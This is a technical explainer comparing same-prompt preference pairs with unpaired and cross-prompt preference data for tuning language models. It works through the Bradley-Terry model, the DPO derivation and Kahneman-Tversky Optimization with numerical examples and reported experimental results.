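# Unpaired and cross-prompt preference data for tuning language models, compared with same-prompt pairs

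## Why preference tuning usually compares two answers to one prompt

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers adjust a model that already writes fluent text so that it more often gives answers people approve of. To guide this, an annotator reads a *prompt* (the question or instruction a user types) with one or more *answers* from the model, and records an opinion. The annotator may be a paid contractor, a user of the product, or another language model used in place of a person.

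Most well-known preference-tuning methods need two answers to the same prompt and a label marking which is better. Some other kinds of preference data are much cheaper to collect. The standard format is mathematically convenient because a quantity that is hard to compute drops out of the equations only when both answers share a prompt.

### From judgements to a tuned model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the procedure that later papers treat as the traditional one. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors and turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

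The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked model-generated answers to about 33,000 prompts, between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a contractor who reads one prompt and ranks nine answers produces 36 comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to track how good the answer is. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

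Reward scores are reliable only for text that resembles the reward model's training data. A language model trained to raise its score can drift into text where the score means little, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the tuned model moves away from a fixed copy of the starting model, called the *reference model*. They usually measure that distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log of the ratio between the tuned model's probability for an answer and the reference model's, averaged over the tuned model's own answers. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

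### Four forms of preference data

Suppose one user asks a model to convert 30 °C to Fahrenheit, and another asks it for a letter contesting a parking fine. The model writes two answers to each request. An annotator or an algorithm could turn these four answers into training data in several ways.

- In a *same-prompt pair*, an annotator reads both temperature conversions and picks the better one.
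- An *unpaired label* is a verdict on one answer alone, such as a thumbs-up under the letter. Nobody needs to have produced a second letter. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a training method on labels of this kind.
- In a *judged cross-prompt comparison*, an annotator reads a temperature conversion and a letter and decides which is the better answer to its own prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that nothing in the theory of reward models rules this out.
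- A *constructed cross-prompt contrast* comes from the training algorithm. It takes an approved answer to one prompt and a rejected answer to another and trains as though the approved one had won a contest. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, form contrasts this way, mostly between prompts on related subjects.

A judged comparison and a contrast constructed from separate judgments can look identical in a data file, each with a winner, a loser and two different prompts, but they carry different information. If one user approves of a temperature conversion and someone else rejects a letter, they may have applied quite different standards, and neither has said which text is better.

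### The Bradley-Terry model and what it leaves open

Competent annotators disagree. The contractors who produced the InstructGPT training data had done well on a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues report that they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A method that learns from comparisons therefore needs a model of choice that allows for chance, and nearly everyone uses the one that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer y to prompt x a reward r(x, y) and assumes that

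$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The symbol ≻ means that an annotator prefers the answer on its left to the one on its right. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%.

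Sun and colleagues set out assumptions that lead to this formula. Every answer has a fixed true value, and each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, then picks whichever answer looks higher. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. If it follows a normal distribution instead, the result is the closely related Thurstone model. These assumptions can fail. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, call Bradley-Terry the dominant approach but point out that people's choices sometimes form a cycle, with a first answer beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first. A model that gives each answer a single score cannot reproduce such a cycle.

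To train a reward model, developers look for the r that makes the recorded choices most likely. Writing y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser, they minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Only differences between rewards appear here, and both rewards in each difference belong to the same prompt. Now add to every reward an amount h(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the answer, a *prompt-specific constant*. For any two answers to x,

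$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+h(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+h(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Adding h(x) to the reward leaves every same-prompt probability unchanged, whatever h is, so collecting more same-prompt pairs cannot determine h. Longer rankings cannot either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves the same invariance for the standard extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings of any number of answers. When the answers are to two different prompts, the constants no longer cancel, because the difference in rewards includes the extra term h(x₁) − h(x₂).

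Suppose the temperature question is prompt A, with answers that have rewards of 4 and 2, and the letter is prompt B, with answers that have rewards of 1 and −1. Adding 3 to both of B's rewards makes them 4 and 2 as well.

| Comparison | Original rewards | After adding 3 to both B rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A's better answer beats A's worse answer | σ(2) = 0.88 | σ(2) = 0.88 |
| B's better answer beats B's worse answer | σ(2) = 0.88 | σ(2) = 0.88 |
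| A's worse answer beats B's better answer | σ(1) = 0.73 | σ(−2) = 0.12 |

Even a million same-prompt judgements on prompts A and B would not show an analyst which of the two columns of rewards is correct, but a few dozen comparisons between A's worse answer and B's better one would.

Statisticians have long used the Bradley-Terry model to rate sports teams. If a chain of matches links every team in a league to every other, the results determine all the ratings up to one shared constant. If two leagues never play each other, each has its own unknown constant, and more matches within either league can't determine which league is stronger. With same-prompt pairs, each prompt is like a separate league whose teams are the answers, often with only two teams and one match. Public chatbot arenas are at the other extreme. Sun and colleagues cite one in which 130 models took part in more than 1.7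 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average.

A reward network does rank the temperature conversion against the letter. It scores text features with the same weights for every prompt, so it cannot freely choose a new constant for each one. But no same-prompt pair in its training data tests that ranking. Ouyang and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem. They note that their loss is "invariant to shifts in reward", so before reinforcement learning they set a bias that gave the contractors' own example answers an average score of zero. This single bias sets the overall reward level but doesn't adjust the relative levels of individual prompts.

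### Direct Preference Optimization, step by step

The missing constant does not matter for the usual training objective. The clearest way to see why is through Rafailov and colleagues' derivation of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits the language model to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In their tests, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

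Start from the objective of the reinforcement-learning stage. For each prompt x, the developer wants the policy π (the tuned model, treated as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability) that maximises average reward minus the penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Writing out the KL divergence brings everything under one average, and dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

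$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right].$$

Next, tilt the reference model towards good answers by multiplying each answer's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β). The products no longer sum to one, so divide them by their total. That total is the *partition function* Z(x), and the tilted model is π\*:

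$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking the log of π\* and substituting it into the minimisation gives

$$\min_\pi\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\log Z(x).$$

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the rewards and the reference model, but not on π, so the choice of π affects only the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

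This is an old result and on its own not much use, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*. It is easy to compute, since it needs only the probability that each of the two models gives to one answer. The awkward part is β log Z(x). Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula for two answers to the same prompt, though, and the awkward part appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

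$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}-\beta\log Z(x)\right).$$

It cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Replace π\* by the model under training, π_θ, and ask it to make the recorded choices likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

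$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each training step raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, though the winner's own probability may not increase. The step is larger when the loser has the higher implicit reward.

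Repeat the substitution with answers to two different prompts and the tidy ending disappears. Write r̂ for the implicit reward. Then

$$r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)=\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)+\beta\big[\log Z(x_1)-\log Z(x_2)\big].$$

Applying the DPO loss across prompts without the bracket assumes that Z has the same value for both, and there is no general reason why it should. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's own answers, so it is large for prompts the reference model handles well and small for those it handles badly. Without Z, the implicit reward measures how far an answer exceeds what the reference model typically achieves on that prompt. A flawless temperature conversion can score close to zero because the reference model already gets such questions right.

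### The example again, with policies

Suppose β = 1 and the reference model is uniform, which gives each of the two answers to a prompt probability ½. For prompt A, the formula for π\* weights the answers by e⁴ and e², which normalise to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. For prompt B, the weights are e¹ and e⁻¹, which give the same probabilities. Adding 3 to both of B's rewards multiplies both weights by e³, but this factor cancels in the normalisation and leaves the best policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any β, any reference model and any prompt-specific constant.

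For both prompts, the implicit reward is log(0.88/0.5) = 0.57 for the better answer and log(0.12/0.5) = −1.43 for the worse. The difference of 3 between the two prompts' original rewards is now entirely in the partition functions, with log Z equal to 3.43 for A and 0.43 for B. If a developer used the implicit rewards in place of the original ones to compare A's worse answer with B's better answer, the predicted probability of preferring A's answer would be σ(−1.43 − 0.57) = σ(−2) = 0.12. Annotators whose choices followed the original rewards would pick A's answer 73% of the time.

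So for choosing among the answers to a given prompt, under this objective, same-prompt pairs are enough. The constants they leave undetermined have no effect on the best policy. (They can affect how smoothly training gets there. With PPO, as the DPO paper notes, a poorly chosen baseline makes the updates noisy, and practitioners spend effort on estimating one.)

### How much is one prompt's improvement worth?

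That argument treats choosing the best policy for each prompt as a separate problem. But real models share their weights across all prompts, so a change that helps one can hurt another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during a DPO run. The average fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start. Training was trading performance on some prompts for performance on others, and the data didn't specify how much a gain on one prompt should count against a loss on another.

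Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. One candidate model corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, which is an improvement of 100 units. Another makes small improvements of 0.2 units on each of the other two. The second candidate wins two of the three comparisons, although its improvements total only 0.4 units. They prove that no algorithm given only win-or-lose records on same-prompt pairs can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of models that training could reach.

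Under Bradley-Terry, if many annotators judge the same pair, the share of votes for the winner shows the size of the gap between the answers as well as its direction, and a gap of 2 means the same on every prompt. But real datasets usually hold a single judgement per pair, so there is no vote share to measure. Where vote shares do exist, they mostly reflect how easy the difference is to notice. An answer with an obvious spelling mistake and one with dangerous medical advice can both lose almost 100% of the time, so Bradley-Terry would treat the two corrections as equally important. This seems to me a more serious problem than the missing votes, since more data would not fix it.

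This gap in the data is separate from the prompt-specific constant. Adding 3 to both of B's rewards leaves the difference between them at 2, and trade-offs between prompts depend on the size of these differences. The gap can also be addressed without comparing answers across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum kept the same-prompt pair and asked annotators how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse, for more than 25,000 pairs. They trained one model on these prices and another on plain wins, then checked both models' implicit reward differences against held-out prices. The squared error of the model trained on prices was about 56% smaller. Some of that improvement may come from a difference in units, because a model fitted to log odds has no particular reason to match the scale of prices, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that wins already contain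 the strength of a preference.

### Why developers collect pairs anyway

Although pairs leave out some information, they are convenient for annotators. To score answers out of seven, an annotator has to apply the same standard for weeks, across recipes, computer code and medical questions. According to Whitfill and Slocum, earlier researchers avoided absolute scores because they were worried about noise, poor calibration between annotators and the mental effort involved. Comparisons avoid some of these problems. If one annotator marks everything two points lower than a colleague, the two points cancel when that annotator compares two answers, just as h(x) does.

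The claim that comparisons are easier to collect than ratings has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Rafailov and colleagues write that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which require someone to write a good answer from scratch. This doesn't show that they are easier to collect than ratings. A fair test would collect both kinds of judgement on the same answers.

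Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, the prompt's difficulty also cannot explain why one of them won. Frauen and colleagues give an example from routing, the practice of sending each user's query to one of several models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model may look worse in the logs because of the queries it received. The prompt is a confounder, meaning that it influences both which answer appears and how well people receive it. Unpaired labels can have the same problem. If most thumbs-down clicks fall on legal letters and most thumbs-up clicks on temperature conversions, a model can learn to avoid whatever is typical of legal letters, including the good ones.

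### What pairs cost

The protection isn't worth its drawbacks when the two answers are nearly alike, which happens often because they usually come from the same model. Sun and colleagues work through a case in which the quality of answers to a prompt follows a bell curve and annotators make more mistakes when the gap is small. Accuracy then depends on the spread of quality multiplied by the annotators' sharpness. When that product is 1, annotators label about 67.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy rises to 77.8% at 4 and only 84.3% at 10. These numbers come from an assumed curve and not from measured annotators, but it is hard to dispute that labels for near-identical answers are close to random.

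Correctly labeled pairs can also do harm when the two answers are similar. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser, so training can widen the gap while the probabilities of both fall and other answers become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed an extreme case using one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its low point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a larger experiment, they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They attribute the effect to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model, and filtering out the most similar pairs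 largely prevented it.

Paired data is also expensive, because someone has to generate at least two answers to each prompt and pay a person to read both carefully. OpenAI had to screen and train its contractors, give them written instructions and provide a shared chat room for their questions. Yin and colleagues add that pairs are especially hard to obtain in sensitive fields such as healthcare, where ethical constraints limit what developers may collect. Users of a finished product normally see only one answer, and they react to that one or not at all. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe preference pairs as scarce and expensive, and simple good-or-bad signals as abundant, cheap and quick to collect. DPO cannot use those signals directly, because with only one answer there is no second β log Z(x) term to subtract.

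## Kahneman-Tversky Optimization: learning from single answers labelled good or bad

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) replaces the missing second answer with a *reference point*, a general level with which it compares each answer's implicit reward. Training raises this reward for approved answers and lowers it for rejected ones, and the distance from the reference point determines the strength of each update. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who devised KTO, later revised the proofs and wording of their theory but did not change the published experimental results.

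### The value function

The name comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. People tend to judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and not by its absolute size. In 1992 Kahneman and Tversky proposed a formula for the subjective value of an outcome o, given a reference point z₀:

$$v(o)=\begin{cases}(o-z_0)^{\alpha} & \text{if } o\ge z_0\\ -\lambda\,(z_0-o)^{\alpha} & \text{if } o<z_0\end{cases}$$

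Their median participant had an exponent α = 0.88, which makes each further dollar count a little less, and λ = 2.25, which makes losses weigh more than gains. This person values a gain of $100 at 57.5 and a loss of $100 at −129.5, so a fair coin toss for $100 is a bad deal for them.

KTO uses the implicit reward r̂ as the outcome. The exponent made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power curve with the logistic function σ, which also flattens out in both directions away from the reference point. The full loss is

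$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-z_0\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is approved}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(z_0-\hat r(x,y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is rejected.}\end{cases}$$

The subscripts stand for "desirable" and "undesirable", and λ_y is whichever of the two weights applies. (The original formula has β outside the bracket, but including it in both r̂ and z₀ is equivalent.) Both weights are 1 by default, so standard KTO isn't loss-averse. It uses the S-shaped curve from prospect theory without the asymmetry between gains and losses, the theory's best-known feature.

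DPO fits the same template. Its loss is −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), so its reference point is the implicit reward of the rejected answer. This loss gets steeper, up to a limit, as the model gets a pair more badly wrong, while KTO's loss flattens out. KTO therefore differs from DPO in both its reference point and the shape of its loss, and comparing the two methods tests both differences together.

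### A reference point borrowed from other prompts

On paper, each prompt has its own reference point:

$$z_0(x)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

This is the average implicit reward of the tuned model's own answers to x, and it would take care of the partition function. For the best policy π\*, every implicit reward equals the true reward minus β log Z(x), and so their average contains the same term:

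$$\hat r(x,y)-z_0(x)=\big[r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)\big]-\big[\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}r(x,y')-\beta\log Z(x)\big]=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}r(x,y').$$

β log Z(x) cancels, just as it does in DPO. What is left is the amount by which an answer beats the tuned model's typical answer to the same prompt.

Nobody computes this quantity during training, because the model would have to write fresh answers at every step. KTO instead takes the m examples that a processor handles together (a microbatch) and shifts the answers along by one, so that prompt 1 gets answer 2, prompt 2 gets answer 3, and the last prompt gets answer 1. It then averages the log ratios of these mismatched texts:

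$$\hat z_0=\beta\,\max\!\left(0,\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right),\qquad y_{m+1}=y_1.$$

If a microbatch holds the temperature question and the parking-fine request from earlier, the computer calculates how likely each model is to answer the temperature question with the letter, and the parking-fine request with the temperature. The correctly matched answers would give a worse baseline because people often picked them out as especially good or bad, so their implicit rewards tend to be extreme.

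The estimate is biased, because a letter pasted under a temperature question is not a sample of what the tuned model would write there. A true KL divergence is never negative, but this average can be, and cutting it off at zero raises the estimate on average. However, a model that has learned to avoid rejected answers may give them less probability after any prompt, which lowers the average. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the shortcut by arguing that people also judge against whatever they have seen recently, but even if they do, that is no reason to expect the two biases to be the same size.

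Each prompt supplies only one mismatched text, which is too little to estimate a reference point for that prompt, so KTO uses one reference point for the whole microbatch. As a result, β log Z(x) no longer cancels exactly. Suppose β = 0.1, and tuning has moved the model a long way on parking letters (a KL of 20) but hardly at all on temperature conversions (a KL of 2). The correct reference points are 2.0 and 0.2, and a shared one might be 1.1. An implicit reward of 1.0 is worse than usual for a letter and far better than usual for a conversion, but KTO places both slightly below the shared reference point.

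The damage is limited because the gradient does not pass through z₀, so the label alone determines whether training pushes an answer's probability up or down. If a model has already had SFT on the same approved answers, the estimate of z₀ soon falls to about zero anyway, so developers can set it to zero and save the computation.

### One update with numbers

The gradient of the loss for one example is

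$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y)=\mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\hat r-z_0)\big[1-\sigma(\hat r-z_0)\big]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

with a minus sign for approved answers and a plus sign for rejected ones. Take a microbatch of two, with β = 0.1 and both weights equal to 1. One user approved a temperature conversion, and another user rejected a letter about a parking fine. The two models give these log-probabilities (the numbers are invented):

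| Text | Tuned model | Reference model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion, after the temperature question | −12.0 | −14.0 | 2.0 |
| Letter, after the parking request | −300.0 | −304.0 | 4.0 |
| Letter, after the temperature question | −420.0 | −421.5 | 1.5 |
| Conversion, after the parking request | −40.0 | −40.5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows average 1.0, so the reference point is ẑ₀ = 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1. The first two rows give implicit rewards of 0.2 for the conversion and 0.4 for the letter.

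The approved conversion is 0.1 above the reference point. Since σ(0.1) = 0.525, its loss is 0.475, and the factor in front of its gradient is 0.1 × 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.0249. The rejected letter is on the wrong side of the reference point, 0.3 above it. Its loss is 1 − σ(−0.3) = 0.574, and its factor is 0.1 × 0.574 × 0.426 = 0.0244. Both factors are close to the maximum, β/4 = 0.025, because both rewards are near the reference point.

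Averaging over the two examples halves these factors. Suppose we use plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, and the two gradients are perpendicular, each with a squared length of 1,000. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the conversion rises by 0.01 × 0.0125 × 1,000 = 0.125, which makes it about 13% more likely. The log-probability of the letter falls by 0.122, which makes it about 12% less likely.

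Now suppose the letter's log ratio had been 60 instead of 4. The tuned model would then be far more likely than the reference model to write a letter that a user disliked. The difference r̂ − ẑ₀ would be 5.9, where the logistic curve is almost flat, so the push would drop to about 1% of its maximum. DPO, by contrast, corrects a pair with 99.7% of its full force when the loser's implicit reward is 5.9 above the winner's.

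### Weights for unequal classes

Users of a product may click thumbs-down ten times as often as thumbs-up, or the reverse. Without an adjustment the larger class would dominate training. With n_D approved and n_U rejected examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\;\le\;\frac32 .$$

For 1,000 approved and 10,000 rejected answers, this means setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D somewhere between 10 and 15. They found the range by trial. A 4:3 ratio of total weight, slightly favouring approved answers, worked best on imbalanced samples from three datasets of human feedback, and 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated answers. The slight preference for approved answers probably reflects the benchmarks, most of which reward correct answers. For a task such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving rejected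 answers more total weight.

Performance can be sensitive to this choice. In one set of runs with equal numbers of approved and rejected answers, halving λ_D cut the score on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 30.5.

The weights correct for the number of labels in each class, but not for differences in the prompts they came from. If the approved answers are all temperature conversions and the rejected ones are all letters, the training data contains no example of a good letter, even if each conversion is counted ten times.

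### What the experiments tested

Before designing KTO, the team tried a cruder method, a version of PPO run on fixed data with a reward of +1 for every winning answer and −1 for every losing one. It performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest. This suggested that a good-or-bad signal might be enough if the loss function had the right shape.

For most of the KTO tests, Ethayarajh and colleagues split existing same-prompt pairs into single answers, assuming that the preferred answer was good and the other was bad. They call this assumption naive, and a rejected answer may indeed be decent if it was only slightly worse than the preferred one. The largest comparison used four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7, 13 and 30 billion), trained on a mixture of three human-feedback datasets. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the example answers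 that SFT would have used as targets.

When SFT came first, KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on Pythia. DPO without SFT tended to produce long, rambling answers that invented further turns of the conversation, so part of KTO's lead here comes from problems DPO has when SFT is skipped, which developers can avoid by doing SFT first.

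The most striking scores come from Zephyr-β-SFT, trained on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The table also includes two variants of KTO, one that fixes the reference point at zero and one that replaces KTO's curve with DPO's −log σ.

| Method | GSM8K (school maths) | BBH (reasoning) | HumanEval (code) | MMLU (knowledge) | TydiQA (multilingual questions) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
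| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 30.1 | 57.2 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 30.1 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 | 58.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 30.7 | 58.0 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, reference point at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 30.7 | 58.5 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with DPO's curve | 42.5 | 43.2 | 30.6 | 58.3 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

KTO scores 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K, and it keeps most of that lead when trained on only one answer per prompt, which halves the data. With DPO's curve (bottom row), KTO scores within 2.5 points of DPO on all six tests, including TydiQA, where standard KTO does worse. Removing the reference point lowers KTO's GSM8K score by 4.0 points, while changing the curve lowers it by 11.0. So in this experiment, most of the advantage seems to come from the flattening curve and little from using unpaired data. In principle, a flattening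 curve could also be used with same-prompt pairs.

The team also tested whether KTO's results depended on the pairs. They randomly discarded up to 90% of the approved answers from Llama-7B's training data and kept all the rejected ones, so most rejected answers no longer had a partner. With λ_D raised to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full set.

Another test trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset in which several volunteers may have answered the same prompt independently. Keeping one answer per prompt removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the answers from the model trained with KTO on this reduced data to the example answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the reduced-data model's lead over DPO could easily be due to chance.

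These results are good evidence that a training algorithm doesn't need to know which answers belong together. They are much weaker evidence about real user feedback, because in every case the approved and rejected answers came from nearly the same mix of prompts. Splitting a pair puts one answer to the same prompt in each group. Picking one answer per prompt at random gives each group a random share of the prompts. The 90% cut kept a random tenth of the approved answers, so the proportion of letters and conversions stayed about the same. None of these tests reproduces the feedback from a product whose users click thumbs-up on conversions and thumbs-down on letters.

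One later dataset does have different prompts for its good and bad examples. For *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked the model Qwen3-8B factual questions with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and then off. They labelled the reasoning good if the model was consistently right only with it (4,830 examples), and bad if the model was consistently right only without it (2,143 examples). No question can appear in both sets, and the sets differ systematically because reasoning helps with one and hurts with the other.

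KTO's results on this data varied with the model. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 67.1% to 69.3%, slightly above SFT's 68.2%, but lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's from 68.4% to 66.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 13.6% to 28.5% with KTO and to 36.1% with SFT. Wang and colleagues had no matched version of the data for comparison, and the other two models learned from Qwen3-8B's reasoning instead of their own, so the mixed results can't be attributed to the prompts.

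### Hard examples, disputed answers and the missing constant

Splitting pairs into separate labels discards information, yet it can improve a model. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this partly to noise in the data. They prove that an example's influence on training tends to zero as its implicit reward moves far from the reference point in either direction, provided the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. If an approved answer remains very unlikely under the model during training, the label may be a mistake, and KTO learns little from it.

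However, a difficult example with a correct label, which might be the one good letter about an unusual point of law, looks the same as a mislabelled one. The KTO paper concedes that the method may ignore data it needs and so underfit complicated preferences. It proposes training for longer with a lower β, which makes the push shrink more slowly as the log ratio grows. With the reference point at zero, a log ratio of 60 leaves about 1% of the maximum push when β is 0.1 but 92% when β is 0.01. A lower β also lets the model drift further from the reference model.

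They also analyse what happens when annotators contradict each other. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a and b, and 60% of annotators prefer a. The best DPO policy sets the odds of a over b to

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}.$$

With β = 0.1, the first factor is about 58. If the reference model favours b by more than 58 to 1, the tuned model will still usually give b, the answer that the minority prefers. A ratio of 58 is a difference of only about 4 in log-probability, which is small for answers hundreds of words long. In KTO's data, a is approved 60% of the time and b 40%, and with equal weights the average update always moves probability towards a.

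Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as a better worst case for KTO, but it is less clearly a flaw in DPO than they suggest. The KL penalty is meant to stop weak evidence from overturning the reference model, and a 60–40 split is weak evidence. KTO's average update, however, never changes direction. With the reference point held fixed, training for long enough would drive the model towards always giving answer a, as if the vote had been unanimous. The team acknowledge in their impact statement that siding with the majority like this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

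Their remaining theorem concerns the prompt-specific constant, which does not affect same-prompt preferences but does change KTO's values if the reference point stays fixed. The two letters from earlier have rewards of 1 and −1, so with a reference point of 0 their values are σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−1) = 0.27. Adding 3 to both rewards raises the values to 0.98 and 0.88. The team conclude that a model can fit people's preferences perfectly without capturing how much they value each answer.

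The theorem depends heavily on its fixed reference point. If the reference point were the tuned model's average reward on each prompt, as in the derivation above, it would also rise by 3 and nothing would change. KTO's loss contains only implicit rewards, computed from the two models' probabilities, and labels from people, so a prompt-specific constant in the true reward can affect training only through the labels. For example, a user who approves every letter with a reward above 0 would accept one of the two originally and both after the increase. Split pairs cannot show this difference, because they always label one answer good and the other bad, however good or bad both are. Most of KTO's published experiments used split pairs and therefore lacked any extra information that absolute labels might offer.

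Even with such labels, KTO's implicit rewards could not represent the constant. The probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to one, so the model cannot make them all more likely at once.

They recommend KTO when feedback arrives as good-or-bad labels, especially if one label is much rarer than the other. If the data consists of pairs with little noise and few contradictions, DPO should do better, because KTO may underfit. If the pairs are noisy and contradictory, as they believe is true of most public datasets, they favour KTO.

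### KTO and DPO in other researchers' hands

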